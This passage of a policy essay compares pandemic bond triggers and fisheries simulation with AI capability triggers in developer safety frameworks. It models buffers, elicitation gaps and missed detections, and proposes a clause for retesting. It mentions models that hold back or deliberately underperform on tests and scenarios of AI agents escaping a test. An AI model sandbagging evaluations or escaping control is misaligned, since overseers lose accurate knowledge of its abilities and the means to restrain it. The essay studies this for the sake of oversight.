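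An invented catalogue of 10,000 simulated years shows how a bond's terms affect its price. In 400 of those years, an outbreak kills more than 250 people. In 100 of the 400, it also kills at least 20 people in a second country. A bond that requires only the first condition would pay out in 4 percent of years, and one that requires both would pay out in 1 percent. If every payout takes all the investors' capital, they will want at least 4 percent extra interest a year for the first bond and 1 percent for the second. A buyer can use the catalogue to estimate how much a stricter condition saves, but still has to decide which outbreaks should trigger a payout.

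The real bonds came in two classes. Class A, worth $225 million, covered influenza and new coronaviruses. Class B, worth $95 million, covered new coronaviruses and several other diseases, including Ebola. The Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021), from the British government's actuaries, lists these conditions for Covid:

- more than 250 cases and at least 250 deaths in developing countries
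- more than 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- laboratory confirmation of at least 20 percent of cases
- cases in at least two countries, with at least 20 deaths across a border
- an accelerating number of cases in developing countries

The Class A bonds required more deaths than the Class B bonds.

#### Ebola without a payout

An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and soon passed 250 deaths. It had killed 2,169 people when GlobalCapital published *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, but the pandemic bonds did not pay out. Their terms required 20 deaths in a second country, and only four people had died in Uganda.

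The facility also had a more flexible pool of cash for outbreaks that did not meet the conditions. It approved grants of $12 million and then $20 million for the Congo outbreak, according to Artemis' *World Bank's PEF to pay another $20m for Congo Ebola response*. This help was available only because the facility's planners had allowed for the trigger to miss an outbreak.

#### Covid and the twelve-week wait

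The World Health Organization declared Covid an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The bonds' 12-week waiting period ran from 31 December to 24 March, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. On 17 April, more than three weeks after that period ended, AIR Worldwide reported that all the conditions had been met.

The facility then allocated $195.84 million, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). This was the most it could pay for a coronavirus. The money went to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and the last of it arrived by the end of September. Class A investors lost only a sixth of their capital, or $37.5 million, because the terms limited coronavirus losses.

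The payment came long after anyone could have contained the virus, but it may still have arrived early enough to help the eligible countries prepare hospitals. They had reported only 4,653 cases when the trigger fired, 0.62 percent of the world total, although testing was scarce in many of them and the true number was probably much higher.

#### The model or the terms

Critics of the World Bank's pandemic bonds said the terms were too demanding and favored investors over the people who needed help. A 2019 Bloomberg article, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized in *World Bank’s pandemic bonds proving problematic*, described an arcane formula that real outbreaks might rarely satisfy.

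Madhav and colleagues reply that the facility was meant to pay for epidemics affecting several countries. They think critics of the Congo decision should have argued about which events the bonds covered, not about how the trigger worked. They accept that the conditions were too complicated and that outsiders could not easily check the growth condition. They suggest that this condition may have been included to assure investors that an outbreak was still getting worse and the money would still be needed.

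The bonds' terms explain the Ebola decision better than a simulation error does. The bonds required 20 deaths in a second country and there were four, so they would not have paid even if AIR Worldwide had known exactly how often every kind of outbreak occurs. A modeling error could have mispriced the bonds, but it would not have changed that result or the 12-week wait, which was in the contract from the start.

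Simulation could still have exposed both problems before the sale, but not if the designers reported only the yearly chance of a payout. They could have shown donors and governments the simulated outbreaks that killed thousands of people in one country and asked whether paying nothing for them was acceptable. They could also have reported how many people had died in each simulated outbreak by the date of payment.

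Madhav and colleagues also warn against designing a trigger around the most recent disaster. The facility was set up after an epidemic spread through several West African countries, but the next large Ebola outbreak stayed almost entirely in one country. A broad catalogue helps prevent this mistake, but only if designers look at the outbreaks their trigger would miss.

Even with better terms, some firings would be open to dispute. Madhav and colleagues give the example of a bond that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. Nineteen patients die within three weeks, and the twentieth dies a week later, when nobody else is infected. Investors might call the payout a false alarm because the outbreak is over, while the government might need the money for work it has already done. More simulations would not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides want the trigger to do different things.

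### Choosing the simulated worlds

Anyone who combines the results of several operating models must decide how much weight to give each. Suppose a rule has a 1 percent chance of letting a stock collapse in one model and a 20 percent chance in another. With 90 percent of the weight on the safer model, the overall risk is 2.9 percent. With equal weights, it is 10.5 percent. If managers accept at most a 5 percent risk, their decision depends on the weights, which usually come from expert judgment.

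Running more simulations reduces uncertainty only about the simulated stock. If that stock never collapses in 200 runs, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its chance of collapse at 1.5 percent per run. With 10,000 runs and no collapse, the bound falls to 0.03 percent. The real stock's risk could be far higher if it breeds more slowly than any of the simulated ones.

Punt and colleagues advise against standards such as a yearly risk of no more than 0.1 percent, because simulations estimate such small probabilities very poorly. They have more confidence in comparisons between rules. A rule that protects the stock better than the alternatives in every operating model is probably the safest choice, even if nobody can reliably estimate its actual risk.

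That comparison tests how robust a rule is across the simulated worlds its designers specified. Only evidence from outside the simulation can show that the real world is one of them. Punt and colleagues suggest starting with a range of operating models broad enough that later discoveries generally narrow it. For southern bluefin tuna, the discovery about past catches widened the range, a sign that the scientists had started with too few possibilities.

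## Simulation tests for AI capability triggers

An AI developer could test a capability trigger much as fisheries scientists test a catch rule. It would simulate a series of models whose true ability it knows, apply the trigger to imperfect test results, and record whether safeguards were ready before the models became dangerous.

No published study appears to have simulated a developer's complete framework, from measurement through trigger to response. Researchers have modeled how tests can miss a dangerous model, and officials have run tabletop exercises on AI crises.

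### From fish stocks to AI models

| In a fishery simulation | In an AI simulation | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| True size and growth of the stock | True capability and its growth | Measured doubling times, with no agreement on whether they will last |
| Size below which the stock is in danger | Dangerous level of capability | Mostly expert estimates |
| Surveys | Capability tests | Many scores |
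| Survey bias | Elicitation gap | Partly measurable by retesting with better tools; a guess if models hold back |
| Harvest control rule | Capability trigger | Published, often without numbers |
| Fishers who exceed the quota | Late or partial safeguards | A few cases, such as OpenAI's Astra |
| Catch given up for safety | Useful work delayed or refused | Visible to developers, but rarely costed |

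The dangerous level is the least certain input, but a simulation of timing needs only its ratio to the alert threshold. If the threshold is a quarter of the dangerous level, capability has to double twice to reach the dangerous level, whether that level is 40-hour tasks or 400-hour tasks. A simulation can therefore test whether the buffer between the two is large enough, though it can't show which capability level is dangerous.

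Suppose that in one pass through the loop, with invented numbers, the dangerous level is 40-hour tasks and the alert threshold is 10-hour tasks. A developer's best model can do 12-hour tasks, but the test understates this by a factor of 1.5 and gives 8, so the trigger does not fire. Capability doubles every four months. Three months later the best model can do 20-hour tasks, the test gives about 13, and the trigger fires. The rule allows three months to put safeguards in place, by which time the best model would be at 34 hours, still below the dangerous level. But staff take five months, and by then the best model has reached 48 hours, so the rule fails because people carry it out too slowly.

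Partial compliance is harder to simulate than a simple delay. In August 2026 OpenAI was running some Astra work under its new security standard while much of the rest was still paused, so a realistic simulation would need a separate date for each kind of work. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if it could not apply its ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels by other means in the interim.

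The comparison with fisheries is weakest on feedback. Smaller catches leave more fish in the sea, but filters on a released model don't slow development of the next one. Only a response that stops or slows training changes the growth of capability, and simulating that response requires including rival developers, who may continue training.

Published frameworks have gaps that would soon become apparent to anyone programming them. Google's framework describes a safety buffer without giving its size, and allows expert opinion to help set off an alert. Google may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level that requires them. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable can also depend on how well other companies protect similar models. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its threshold without safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether this covers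 internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the leading developers' frameworks more broadly for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide.

A programmer would have to fill each gap in the developer's rule with an assumption. Even before the first simulation run, these assumptions would give the developer a list of what the rule leaves open.

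### Three buffers in three worlds

The following test is illustrative and does not describe any real model. It compares buffers of 2, 4 and 8 times, which put the alert threshold at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the dangerous level. It assumes that capability doubles every 3, 4 or 7 months, and that the developer tests every 3 months and needs 3 months to respond.

Rearranging the earlier buffer formula for a test with no elicitation gap gives

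spare time in months = *D* × log₂(buffer) − 6

where *D* is the doubling time in months, and the six months are the longest wait for a test plus the response.

| Doubling time | Twofold buffer | Fourfold buffer | Eightfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 months | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 months | 1 | 8 | 15 |

A negative number is how long models spend above the dangerous level without safeguards, and a positive number is how long users put up with safeguards before anyone needs them. The period of unneeded safeguards can be up to three months longer if a test catches the crossing immediately.

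No buffer does well in all three worlds. The eightfold buffer is never late, but if capability doubles every seven months, it restricts models at least 15 months too soon. The twofold buffer causes very little needless restriction but is late in two of the worlds.

These figures assume a perfect test. An elicitation gap of 1.5 subtracts *D* × log₂(1.5) months from every entry, or about 2.3 months when capability doubles every four months. The fourfold buffer then leaves a shortfall of about 0.3 months instead of two months to spare.

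| Doubling time, with a gap of 1.5 | Twofold buffer | Fourfold buffer | Eightfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −4.8 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | −4.3 | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| 7 months | −3.1 | 3.9 | 10.9 |

Compared with the fourfold buffer, the eightfold buffer now removes a total of about 2.1 months of lateness across the three worlds but adds about 11.9 months of early safeguards. A designer who thinks the worlds equally likely should prefer the larger buffer if a month of unprotected danger is worse than about six months of needless restriction. Most people would probably accept that trade for a possible pandemic, but they might not if the response were to halt all development.

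A better option in this example is to keep the fourfold buffer and test every month. Testing monthly adds two months to each entry in the fourfold column, so the safeguards are never late, and it brings only a third as much extra restriction as the eightfold buffer. This comparison leaves out the cost of the extra tests.

Punt and colleagues do not count a study as management strategy evaluation if it assumes that managers can set and apply the fishing rate exactly. By that standard, these tables are only a first step. A full simulation would add random test errors, jumps in capability between models, and staff who sometimes respond late, then run each rule thousands of times.

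### A formal model of missed crossings

The closest published work, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), covers the measurement half of the loop. In its model, all dangers lie on a single scale and each test looks for one level of danger. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss an ability but cannot report one that is absent, so the estimate is never too high.

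The quality of the tests at each level *u* is a detection rate, *r*(*u*). If a model's true level is *y* and the threshold is *y*\*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

For example, at a constant rate of 0.5, a model five units above the threshold has an 8 percent chance (exp(−2.5)) of going undetected. At a rate of 2, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

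Bova and colleagues used invented rates to compare good and poor testing. Danger rose by one unit per period on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Good tests, which had four times the detection rate of poor ones, detected the crossing an average of 0.5 periods after it happened, compared with 1.5 for poor tests. The researchers then assumed that few tests covered levels above 6. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10 percent with good tests and 40 percent with poor ones. When they also moved the threshold into the thinly tested range, the chance exceeded 80 percent with either kind of test.

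A developer therefore needs good tests on both sides of its threshold. Tests just below it show that danger is approaching, and tests above it give the developer another chance to notice a crossing that the lower tests missed. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between the current frontier and more severe dangers. In another simulation, competition led developers to cut spending on new tests. Their estimates of danger stayed accurate for a while, then fell far behind just after models passed the threshold.

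The model has two limits as a test of triggers. First, danger grows at the same pace whatever the tests find, so the model leaves out the effect of any response to them. Second, the tests never give false positives, so the model can show the benefit of a more cautious threshold but not the false alarms it would cause. The researchers also tried to fit real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research into the model, but concluded that detection rates are hard to infer from published results.

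Bova and colleagues review models of races between AI companies, in which companies typically compete by giving up safety for performance. The detection model is simple enough to put inside a race model. This would supply some of the missing feedback, but the result would still depend on assumed payoffs.

### Crises played out by officials

Tabletop exercises provide evidence about the response, because real people have to decide what to do. Girven reports that RAND, an American research organization, ran nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours in all. At two hours per run, that is roughly 13 players in each.

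The exercises most relevant to triggers, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival developer published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the ministers lost their influence over the supplier.

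Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand what separated the two. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer. Acting against that developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They listed agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance among their priorities.

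American players had trouble deciding who was responsible for an attack. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), four groups advised the president on a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Players in seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* also struggled to attribute attacks and respond in time. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how long they thought they had to act, which depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence.

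These findings matter for calibration mainly because they affect the estimate of response time. A developer that assumes three months may be counting only the technical work and not the weeks people spend arguing over what has happened. In the fourfold example with a four-month doubling time and no elicitation gap, two months of argument would use up all the spare time.

The exercises can't show which threshold is best because they start with the crisis already under way, and no group replays the crisis with an earlier alert. Evidence on how well people perform is also scarce. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a literature review, found only three papers that dealt with assessing participants.

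Language models could make exercises much faster to repeat. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), one model simulated a whole group of players in an exercise about responding to an AI incident. The players draw an incident at random and then deal with a series of complications. A game may take people 20 minutes or more, but the simulation took less than one. At a minute each, one computer could run 10,000 games in a week.

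However, simulated players may not behave like a developer's staff. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. Both sides found ways to avoid war until the designers told one of them to settle the dispute on its own terms, and then the conflict turned nuclear. The designers had made only a few runs and could not be sure what caused the difference. If AI players stood in for a safety team, an instruction to "protect the company" might similarly determine the result in advance.

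### Rehearsing a developer's framework

Developers have promised drills since the first frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 made its Preparedness team responsible for managing safety drills. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's aim to "stress-test against the pressures of our business", pressures that a computer simulation would miss.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that the company runs exercises in which teams work through possible scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. One scenario AI executives are discussing is a swarm of agents escaping from a test. But Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that much of this planning concerns the political aftermath, including how to brief Congress before it writes new laws.

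The voluntary guidance three American agencies published that month also recommends drills, along with severity scores and outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance applies to incidents during training and testing. A drill for a capability trigger would start earlier, with a test score rather than an incident.

No developer appears to have published the results of such a drill, though it would be fairly easy to run. Managers could give the safety team an invented set of scores just above the alert threshold, without warning, on a day when a release is due. They would record how long the team took to declare that the trigger had fired, who objected, and when the first safeguard was working. The drill would test the staff, unlike OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, which tested its monitors. Ten drills would give a range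 of response times that a simulation could use instead of a single guess.

### Can anyone simulate progress that nobody understands?

AI researchers disagree about the basic shape of growth in AI capabilities, whereas biologists understand the limits on fish population growth fairly well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on whether and when AI systems will improve their successors faster and faster.

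The disagreement affects how long a buffer lasts. Suppose capability takes four months to double after it passes the alert threshold, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. A fourfold buffer then lasts six months, instead of the eight it would last under steady doubling, and leaves no time to spare. An eightfold buffer lasts seven months instead of twelve, so the spare time falls from six months to one. A developer that simulated only steady doubling would be far too confident in the larger buffer.

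Fisheries scientists also began with disputed models, as with southern bluefin tuna, but they could fit each model to a long record of catches and surveys, which ruled out many possibilities. AI developers have only a few years of scores from tests that keep changing. Punt and colleagues warn that a badly done evaluation is likely to be less useful than the older approach of making the best possible assessment and taking ad hoc advice.

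A more persuasive reply is that people can use a simulation to reject a rule without knowing which simulated world matches the real one. Punt and colleagues list this among the main uses of the method. In the second table above, the twofold buffer is three to five months late at every doubling time. With the same test schedule, response time and elicitation gap, it would be in time only if capability took more than 14 months to double, far longer than the measured doubling times. People who disagree about whether capability doubles every three months or every seven can therefore still agree to drop that buffer.

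This kind of agreement is limited to rules that fail in every world. The fourfold buffer is late in two worlds and early in the third, so choosing it still requires judging which worlds to take seriously.

### Developers who change the rule

A simulation holds a rule fixed, but a developer can change its real one. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author claims significant responsibility for the change, notes that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise away key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A simulation of the earlier promise to pause would therefore have tested a firmer commitment than Anthropic had actually adopted.

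Developers can also react in less visible ways, such as training models on material close to the tests or explaining an alert away. Bova and colleagues expect such motivated reasoning to be common near a deadline.

Some of these reactions are easy to include in a simulation. Suppose a developer raises its alert threshold by half after an apparently false alert, shrinking a fourfold buffer to 2.7 times. If capability doubles every four months, the safeguards for the next dangerous model will be about 0.3 months late, just as they would be if a test understated ability by a factor of 1.5. A simulation could compare a rule that allows such changes with one that forbids them.

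We can only guess how often developers would bend a trigger rule under pressure. Fisheries scientists can use past seasons to estimate how far fishers exceed their quotas, but there are only a few recorded cases of AI companies under pressure, at a few firms. The safest use of a simulation may be to find out how far a rule can be bent before the safeguards come too late. If one modest change to the threshold is enough to delay them that long, outsiders know to watch the clause that sets it.

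Like the quantitative risk models, these simulations can give results that look more precise than they are. An entry such as "0.3 months late" looks like a forecast, but if the response takes a month more or less than assumed, every number in the table moves by a month, and entries near zero could switch between early and late. Developers could avoid some of this problem by publishing which rules fail under which assumptions, without turning the results into a probability of catastrophe.

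### An exceptional-circumstances clause

A tested rule also needs a way to detect when real conditions have moved outside the simulated range. The following draft shows what a clause for an AI trigger might contain. The time limits are only suggestions.

> Before adopting the rule, the developer publishes the range of test results its simulations predict for each test date. It treats the alert as having fired, and begins the response at once, if (1) a test result is above the published range; (2) a retest with better tools reveals a larger elicitation gap than the one used in the simulations; (3) a drill or a real response takes longer than the time allowed in the simulations; (4) a scheduled test is more than 30 days late; or (5) a model below the alert threshold contributes to a near miss that the developer had expected only from a more capable model. If a result is below the range, a different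 team repeats the test within 30 days, in case the test was faulty or the model deliberately underperformed. A named reviewer outside the product teams decides whether these conditions apply. The developer returns to the ordinary rule only after it has published the cause and rerun the simulations with that cause included. Until then, it may not raise the alert threshold.

Suppose the model could complete 8-hour tasks in the latest test. With doubling times between three and seven months, the next result, three months later, should be between about 11 and 16 hours. A result of 20 hours would mean capability is doubling every 2.3 months. A fourfold buffer would then be about a month and a half too short even with a perfect test, so the developer should not wait for the score to reach the alert threshold.

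Like its fisheries counterpart, the clause would cause some false alarms. If 2.5 percent of simulated results fall above the range and the developer tests four times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent a year. That seems tolerable if the response begins with extra security and preparation, but it would be harder to defend if training stopped every time the clause was triggered.

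Fisheries managers can use such a clause to raise a catch as well as lower it. This version works in only one direction, because a developer under commercial pressure could otherwise claim exceptional circumstances whenever an alert was inconvenient. The condition on late tests is based on the whaling procedure's penalty for missing surveys. Publishing the expected results beforehand follows a recommendation by Bova and colleagues that testers register what they expect to see if current estimates are accurate and what they expect to see if the estimates are biased.

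The second condition covers a danger that the published range would not reveal. If the elicitation gap grows steadily, true capability could double every three months while scores double every four months, and every score would still fall well inside the range. Only a separate attempt to elicit more capability from the same model could expose the difference, so the developer would have to schedule those attempts even when ordinary results look normal.
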